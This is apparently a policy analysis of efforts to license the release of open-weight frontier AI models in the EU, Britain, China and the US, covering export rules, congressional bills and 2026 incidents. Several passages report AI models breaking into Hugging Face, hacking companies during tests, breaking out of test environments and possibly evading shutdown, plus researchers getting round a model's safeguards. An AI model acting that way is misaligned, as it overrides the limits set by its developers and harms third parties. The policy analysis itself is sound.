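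The European duties count against the idea that weak evidence of risk explains the American outcome. Negotiators agreed on these binding rules for the largest open models in the same month that Bommasani and colleagues found little evidence of marginal risk. The weak evidence may still have discouraged anyone from proposing stricter rules.

### A power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

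Suppose a French company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Once it has notified the Commission, run its tests and written its reports, it can lawfully upload the weights without waiting for the Commission to reply.

The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order does not recover copies that people have already downloaded. To keep the weights private, officials would have to issue a stop order before the developer uploads them.

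A developer usually knows before training ends that a model will pass 10^25 operations, so it can notify the Commission weeks or months before release. Officials could use that time to ask questions and hint at fines, and a cautious company might wait until they seemed satisfied. That would be de facto licensing, as in the case of GPT-5.6. But the notification itself gives officials no right to refuse a release, and a developer confident in its tests could publish without waiting.

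### Britain's postponed bill

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, then the opposition Labour Party's spokesperson on digital policy, told The Guardian that developers of large AI models should need a licence, as companies do for medicines and nuclear power. Labour won a large majority in the July 2024 general election. A British government with a large majority rarely loses a vote on its own bills, and no governor or president can veto them. Yet by December 2026 Labour had introduced neither a licence nor any other law on frontier models.

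The previous, Conservative government had decided against a new law. In its white paper of March 2023, it asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five broad principles to AI in their own fields. No regulator was responsible for general-purpose models. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, but only once the risks were better understood.

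Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative programme, repeated the aim without naming a bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would follow within a year. By February 2025 the press was reporting that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the new Trump administration and partly because they feared driving AI companies away. In June Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which musicians and publishers were fighting the government, and the legislation was expected to be delayed by at least another year.

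In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated on 30 November that agreement on international principles should come first. A committee can put pressure on the government, but the government controls most of the time available for passing laws. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, got a bill for a new AI authority through the House of Lords in 2024 without government backing, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election.

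Britain would probably have had no licence even if the bill had arrived on time. Kyle described a law that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, more independence. Such a law could have required companies to submit models for testing without requiring the models to pass before release.

American politics seems to have affected Britain indirectly, because ministers did not want to regulate American companies more strictly than Washington did. Competition from Chinese open models is a poor explanation for the early delay, because Labour left the bill out of its programme six months before DeepSeek released R1. The reported reasons for the later postponements concerned the United States, investment and copyright.

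### Chinese permission for chatbots

China has gone the furthest of these governments in requiring permission for AI, but only for services. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers almost any chatbot. Officials test the model, partly on politically sensitive subjects, and the company must wait until they are satisfied, even though the Chinese word for the procedure means "filing". By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services.

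China's rules cover services offered to the public inside the country. They do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop models without offering such a service, so a developer can publish weights without registering. If another company builds a public chatbot on those weights, that company has to register it. Under technical guidance from February 2024, service providers that used someone else's foundation model were to choose a registered one. This gave developers that wanted Chinese business customers a commercial reason to register.

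The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of China's early rules on algorithms and AI, which helps explain the gap. A regulator who cares mainly about what the Chinese public reads can wait until somebody turns the weights into a chatbot. Waiting would not work for a regulator worried about biological weapons, because a malicious user can run the model privately.

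A general AI law might have closed the gap. AI legislation was in the Chinese legislature's work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars have written their own drafts. The best known, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require permits for AI on a "negative list" of especially risky uses and products. Its 2024 version would also exempt people who gave away components for AI development from liability if they clearly explained the functions and risks. Providers of free, open-source AI could have their liability reduced or removed if they had a sound compliance system. A rival draft that legal scholars published the same year also favoured lighter treatment of open-source developers.

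These drafts have no legal force, but they show that Chinese experts who accepted permits in principle still wanted to protect open release. The government also publicly supported open release. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, President Xi again emphasised open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models.

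Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, from June 2026, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The commerce ministry led the talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

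### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of export controls. The catalogue has a prohibited list of technologies that nobody may export and a restricted list of technologies that need an export licence. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

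The thresholds for large models appear in Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine Nanfengchuang. A model's core technology would go on the restricted list if it met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The last condition is odd for a rule about release, because a developer can't be sure of a model's rank before outsiders have tested it, and the rank falls as competitors improve. But it covers strong models that are too small for the other two conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit, but Rong places it in the top ten.

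The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", the category most closely tied to national security. Separate thresholds cover AI agents, including ones that can plan at least 20 steps with high accuracy or choose reliably among 200 tools.

The treatment of open weights depends on when the developer publishes them. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the controls. Rong concludes that the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt even though both exceed 2 trillion parameters, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is equally large but closed, is not.

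The crucial text for new releases is a set of answers from China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026). The ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify for "automatic licensing" and similar conveniences, and says that companies could "basically" go ahead with such exports as soon as they report them. It therefore treats posting weights as an export, which American law generally does not.

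Hosted services would face fewer restrictions than open releases. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. It would need a licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's servers. The American framework of August 2026 instead restricts open releases less than hosted services.

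### Whether an automatic licence is a licence

If the ministries adopt the catalogue as described, it would apparently be the first law to require developers to get a government licence before publishing the weights of a leading model. It would bind companies with staff and assets in China, so enforcement would be far easier than it is for Washington against Moonshot. The difficulty is that a licence requirement allows an official to refuse publication.

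An ordinary licence for restricted technology meets that requirement. The ministry has 30 working days to decide whether to allow the export in principle, and after the company signs a contract it has another 15 to issue the licence. It can refuse. If "automatic" has its usual meaning in trade law, officials must approve every complete application, so the procedure amounts to registration. As the ministry describes it, then, the draft would not create a licensing regime for open weights.

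This is less certain than it seems, because the word "basically" leaves room for exceptions that the ministry has not described. Automatic licensing also can only apply to the restricted list, since exports on the prohibited list cannot be licensed. A developer who trained a model on core data would presumably be unable to publish it at all. An official who thought a model belonged on the prohibited list could therefore stop its release, even if the rules generally made open-source releases easier.

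The ministries could also easily turn the automatic licence into a real one by revising their own rules, without waiting for the legislature to pass an AI law. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so.

The government shares only some of the motives of Western supporters of licensing. The ministry mentions loss of control and the danger that malicious groups could obtain AI that writes harmful code. But Rong traces much of the impetus to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also cites experts who want to prevent the outflow of core technologies.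 A rule with that purpose protects a national asset but does not stop users in China from running a dangerous model.

Companies appear to have influenced the draft. For *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, interviewed two lawyers who took part in the consultations. They recalled that the technical criteria kept changing after an initial version some months earlier, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in reassuring businesses, and the earlier version isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the treatment of open source changed. Still, the outcome for open models is close to the mildest option reported in the summer.

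### Registration in the meantime

One part of the package took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. This duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and in any other situation the ministry expressly specifies (商务部, 2026).

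That list does not name open release, but uploading weights under the MIT licence plausibly counts as licensing, because it gives everyone, including people abroad, permission to use them. The form is poorly suited to such a release because it has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, while a public upload has no particular recipient and usually no price.

DeepSeek and MiniMax took the cautious view. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that both had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) described this as clearance, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called it an approval. The announcement supports neither description, because it sets no waiting period and gives officials no grounds for refusing a registration.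 Officials could still pressure a company after reading its form, as American officials did with OpenAI, but the two known registrations went through within six days of the rule's publication.

On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals. The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. The ministries took about a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finish the one they proposed in January 2025. At that pace, the automatic licence would arrive between spring and autumn 2027.

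## What could bring licensing back

China could tighten its export catalogue without legislation, but an American licence would need an act of Congress, which often regulates a technology only after something has gone visibly wrong with it.

### Focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new law becomes likely when a problem has people's attention, specialists have a solution ready and the politics are favourable. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, because attention moves on or people feel the government has dealt with the problem.

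Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which can open the way for new policy. He defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or point to greater harm in future, and that officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. The grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on who should pay for oil spills, but it passed a law 17 months after the accident, with many earlier drafts to work from.

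An oil spill has an obvious source. After an AI incident, legislators could blame the developer, the attacker or the victim's poor security, and a licence to publish weights makes sense only if they blame the publication. An incident would have to meet these conditions to produce one:

1. The harm is visible, with identifiable victims.
2. Investigators can credibly trace it to a model whose weights somebody had published.
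3. A closed model would not have enabled the same harm equally well.
4. A licensing proposal that covers open weights is already in draft.
5. Lawmakers who support the proposal can get it passed.

Tracing harm to an open model is difficult. OpenAI could identify its own models as the source of the July break-in at Hugging Face because it had been running them and had records of their activity. Nobody keeps such records for a copy of an open model on a criminal's computer, so investigators depend on whatever traces the attacker leaves. Closed models may therefore be blamed for a larger share of the harm than they cause.

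The condition about closed models is the marginal risk test applied after the harm has occurred. Opponents of licensing will raise it, though angry legislators may ignore it.

A licence for all frontier models could come about more easily than one for open-weight models alone. A disaster involving a closed model might persuade Congress to require approval before any release, and if the law defined "release" broadly, it would cover open weights too.

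### The incidents of 2026

| Event in 2026 | Visible harm? | Published model to blame? | Beyond the reach of a closed model? | What followed in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos (April) | No, only a warning | No | No | Discussion draft in June, FRONTIER Act on 23 July |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face (July) | Yes, to one company | No | No | AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
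| Anthropic's and Meta's models hack companies during tests (disclosed by early August) | Yes, but limited | No | No | Senate talks in September, SAFE AI Act outline on 19 November |
| Break-ins at South Korean financial institutions (September and October) | Yes | Reportedly, a DeepSeek model | Unclear | House committees recommend limits on Chinese models on 20 November |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks (from September) | Yes, spread over many victims | In part | Doubtful | MONITOR Act on 3 December, with no known link to the attacks |

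None of these events met all the conditions. Before December, Congress also appears to have had no bill requiring approval for every frontier release, and supporters of licensing never had enough votes to pass it.

Mythos helped win support for a federal AI bill without harming anyone. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, became the original FRONTIER Act in July.

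The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is an even clearer case of a proposal that came before the event used to promote it. The bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in, so the break-in can't have inspired it. But the incident did bring the bill attention, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited it as an example of the danger when they announced the bill on 23 July (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

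The sponsors also cited the export controls on Anthropic's models, an episode that again concerned a closed model, Fable 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later in June.

The July break-in gave advocates of open weights an argument, since a Chinese open model had helped Hugging Face respond. Lieu said in an August interview that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Rep. Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A legislator who wanted to prevent another break-in had no obvious reason to start with open models.

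The autumn attacks are better evidence for supporters of licensing. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The resold access suggests that many attackers had an alternative to open weights. The agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise was also too steady to be a focusing event, with no single day or victim to represent it.

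The South Korean break-ins come closest to meeting the conditions for licensing, because investigators could identify a particular open model. But that model, DeepSeek, is Chinese, which illustrates a general problem for supporters of licensing in Washington. As long as the best open models come from China, a serious incident with an open model will probably involve a Chinese one, and the easiest response will be to restrict Chinese models. The House committees recommended such restrictions and left American developers free to publish their own models.

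### How far the incidents moved Congress

The summer's incidents changed what legislators were willing to discuss. In mid-September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences three years earlier, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The next day, more than a dozen groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that the incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts made binding government standards necessary. The groups asked for compulsory independent audits and closer examination of models before deployment, but not for licences.

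Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and, according to Stan, let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the committee could not consider a bill until after the election.

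The incidents therefore produced many proposals but no Senate committee vote that autumn. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Perhaps no incident had yet been bad enough to prompt a vote. It is also early to judge, because even the oil spill law took 17 months.

Warnings from inside the industry can prompt bills too. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to the July petition by AI employees, which gathered more than 1,300 signatures, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The bill would have the government's AI testing center track how well AI systems can develop their successors, but it wouldn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

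### Five bills and one licence

The main bills differ most in who must act before a model is released. The table lists the SAFE AI Act as a bill, although its sponsors had published only a discussion draft by early December.

| Bill | Is it a licence? | Does it cover open weights? | What about modified copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | No, it creates a stop order | Not as written, according to Lieu | Its financial thresholds would exclude almost everyone who modifies a model |
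| Original FRONTIER Act (July) | No, it combines transparency duties with a stop order | Yes | The original training counts towards a copy's compute |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No, but the government could block dangerous models | Yes, if it keeps the original definitions | The same as the original, on the same condition |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Close to one, with compulsory standards and a power to block release | Yes, if deployment includes publishing weights | Depends on how far the developer's liability extends |
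| MONITOR Act (December) | Yes | Yes, if release includes publishing weights | Depends on whether someone who fine-tunes a model needs approval |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop. Possible triggers include a model that evades shutdown, or conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

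Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem", because a company can't repair copies that other people hold and alter. He did not rule out including open models in the alert system later. Under the bill, officials must consider how developers make weights available when deciding which companies to cover. This factor could count for or against covering open models.

A kill switch that applied only to closed models might make open ones more attractive, especially abroad. Foreign governments were already uneasy about Washington's control over American models, and Politico cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". A foreign ministry worried about a kill switch could run an open-weight model on its own servers.

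Under the original FRONTIER Act bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license auditors, called independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have to hire one, but they would not need permission to release a model.

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) nevertheless deal with open weights more carefully than the earlier proposals in Congress did. Under the bill, deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, which covers an upload to Hugging Face. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that sold a hosted model for three months and then decided to publish the weights would have to publish a new report, with a fresh risk assessment, before or at the time of the upload.

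The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can find in similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite Wikipedia as an existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. Another clause weakens this rule by covering help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that last year's open model already made the same help public. The dispute over baselines would then move from policy papers to the courts.

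A modified copy counts as a frontier model if the original training and the later changes together used more than 10^26 operations. Someone who spends $1,000 fine-tuning a model already above that threshold therefore has a frontier model. It is less clear whether this person is a "frontier developer" with a duty to publish a report, because a frontier developer is defined as someone who used that much computing power to train the model.

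Most of the stricter duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending. A developer would need an independent verifier only if, over 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Meta and Amazon would probably qualify. A start-up such as Reflection AI could publish a frontier model without a verifier. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

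The stop order could take effect before a developer uploaded a model's weights. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the restriction only on new findings. If the developer asked for an expedited hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

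Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills of December because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, with independent organisations verifying the developer's work. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is a fair description for closed models, but the bill would be a much larger change for open ones, which the administration's framework reportedly excludes.

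Modified copies would be the hardest part of licensing open models. Romney's bill of 2024 treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as its developer. If the MONITOR Act did the same, everyone who adapted a covered open model would need approval before posting the result. If it ignored modified copies, someone could remove an approved model's safeguards and lawfully repost it. It would probably be better to judge the original on the assumption that people will modify it, and not to require approval for small changes, though many capable open models might then fail the review.

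**The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the bill in November. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Rep. Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the outline, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

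This is a licence if a developer must wait for the evaluators to confirm that a model meets the standards, but not if the developer may go ahead unless the secretary objects.

### Would SAFE end open releases?

Critics argue that the SAFE AI Act would end open releases of American frontier models even if it never mentioned them. Their argument has two parts, one about liability and one about testing.

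Under the draft, a developer would be liable when its model took unintended actions against third parties. A company that publishes weights cannot supervise the copies, yet it might have to pay for what thousands of them do, so its lawyers would probably tell it not to publish.

If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank and it does, the action might not count as "unintended", because the criminal intended it. Depending on the wording, the developer might therefore not be liable for the kind of misuse that most worries critics of open weights. The rule fits a model that goes wrong by itself, as happened at Hugging Face. Congress could also end the developer's liability once someone else has substantially altered the model, though that would protect the developer in the cases where the safeguards are gone.

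Testing could be the bigger obstacle. As under Anthropic's framework, an open model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passed because of its safeguards. The objection could well be right about the most capable American open models, but it is overstated if it means all open releases, since smaller and weaker models might be unaffected.

Supporters can reply that a model that fails such a test should stay private. That reply is reasonable if the test measures danger well and users cannot download an equally capable Chinese model instead. Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only 18 months after it became law. If open models kept trailing closed ones by about three or four months, several more generations of open models would be public by then.

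### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals it had advocated since June.

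Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, so the bill would not create a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the judge would not defer to the department and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.

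These are serious faults, especially for open weights, since a developer could upload a model while the lawyers were still preparing the petition. But the judge's role has merit. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case. If model weights count as speech, a licensing law may need a similar procedure. A better version would let the department delay the weights' release for a few days while the court decided, and would require the judge to consider both kinds of harm.

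Hashim also praises the draft's rules on company security and its provisions for models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs conceded that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

The episode suggests that the industry's safety-minded companies can't be relied on to secure a licensing regime. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases that failed safety tests, but four months later his company's draft made that power harder to use. Anthropic's caution is understandable because the government had by then shut down its models, but other developers could become cautious for the same reason.

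### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI had decided few races. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety had done well. Legislators who feared attack advertisements from Leading the Future, an industry group, may now fear them less.

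The bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, as Romney's did in 2025. Romney was retiring, but Schiff's term runs until 2031, so Schiff can reintroduce the MONITOR Act and spend two years on it. Democrats will also chair the committees and will no longer need Cruz's agreement to hold a vote.

A licensing bill will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Unless the Senate changes its rules, most bills also need 60 votes there to end debate. Some Republicans may help. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act, Moran supports the AI Kill Switch Act, and Hawley has wanted federal oversight since 2023. But voting to override the president on open weights would be a much bigger step than cosponsoring a bill to shut down rogue models.

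Trump might conceivably sign a law licensing closed models, since his administration has already held one back. But officials can now influence developers without giving them deadlines or appeals, and a statute that provided both would take away some of the White House's freedom. For open models, the White House has promised since 2025 to let developers decide whether to release them.

### The states

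California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. None of them gives a state official the power to approve a release.

A state could introduce licensing itself. Several of the leading American developers are based in California, so a Californian licence would apply to them without federal legislation. None of the three main federal bills of December would override stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have blocked many such laws. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027.

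A state licence would have the same First Amendment problem as a federal one. Opponents would also argue that one state was regulating publication for the whole country. A developer could avoid the licence by moving or by having a subsidiary elsewhere release the weights. A state is more likely to require outside audits first, which would at least produce test results that a later licensing office would want.

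### What the polls can show

Americans supported government approval of some AI systems in the 2022 and 2023 polls, so public opinion was never the main obstacle. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited a more recent AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems (Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A Transformer poll released in December found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down.

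The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and the fight over SB 1047 showed how much a pollster's description of a bill can change the answers. Nobody can guarantee the shutdown of a published model, so any of the 86 percent who insisted on that guarantee would have to oppose publishing powerful models at all. Probably few respondents had thought of this. A question that mentioned the drawbacks, such as more expensive software or greater reliance on a few companies, might get a very different result.

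Polls matter more when the issue affects how people vote. Legislators can't ignore a view that 10 percent of voters hold strongly enough to change their votes, but they can ignore one that 86 percent hold weakly.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Technical progress could change the argument over licensing. If a developer could train a model so that nobody could cheaply restore a dangerous ability, publishing its weights would be safer.

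In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, with little loss of other abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and the experiment did not use models of frontier size. Earlier methods, which tried to make refusals hard to remove after training, proved fragile when other researchers varied the attack.

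Filtering training data would also be harder for hacking than for biology. A model can write good software without detailed knowledge of virology, but repairing a software flaw takes many of the same skills as finding one.

Durable safeguards would weaken the case for licensing, which rests on the premise that anyone can remove a model's protections. But they might also make a licensing law easier to pass, because officials could set a specific requirement. A developer would get permission to publish a model by showing that outside experts with a fixed budget had failed to restore the dangerous ability. Open developers would find this less frightening than having to prove that a model is harmless.

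### An agreement with China

An agreement that bound both the United States and China would answer the objection that American restraint only helps Chinese developers. MacCarthy and Amodei want some form of cooperation, and Britain's prime minister wants common principles in place before Britain passes a law. China's draft export rule would also give Beijing legal power to withhold the weights of the country's leading models, if it chose to stop approving open releases automatically.

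Such an agreement would be easier to check than one about training, because uploads are public. Each government could watch the other's companies without sending inspectors.

A government could still cheat by arranging a release and calling it a leak, and companies in France or elsewhere might keep publishing weights. The United States and China also have different aims in controlling weights, since the United States wants other countries to build on American open models, while China is trying to keep core technology at home. The two might agree to hold back models that can help make biological weapons, because neither gains when a third party makes them. They are less likely to agree on models that can help with hacking, because both use hacking themselves.

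### Evidence against a revival

A weaker law could prevent licensing for years. If Congress passed a stop order and some reporting duties in 2027, many members would consider the problem solved. Hashim made this complaint about Anthropic's draft. Similarly, Congress had less reason to return to the subject of oil spills after it passed the oil spill law.

An exemption for published weights in that law would be a worse sign for licensing. The administration's August framework reportedly has one, and the AI Kill Switch Act, as Lieu describes it, would effectively exempt them too. Companies that build their businesses on an exemption defend it, and a later Congress would have to take it away from them to require licenses.

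The harm might also stay manageable. If the autumn attacks declined once companies improved their security, Britain's cyber agency would have been right that ordinary precautions were enough. The case for licensing would then depend again on forecasts about biology, as it did in 2023. If criminals kept buying illicit access to closed models, investigators would seldom find an attack that would have been impossible without published weights.

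The most telling evidence would come from a disaster that met the conditions. Suppose investigators traced many deaths to an American open-weight model that had done something no closed model would do, at a time when Schiff's bill was ready and Democrats controlled both houses. If Congress responded only with lawsuits and better security, it would be hard to name another condition that licensing had lacked.
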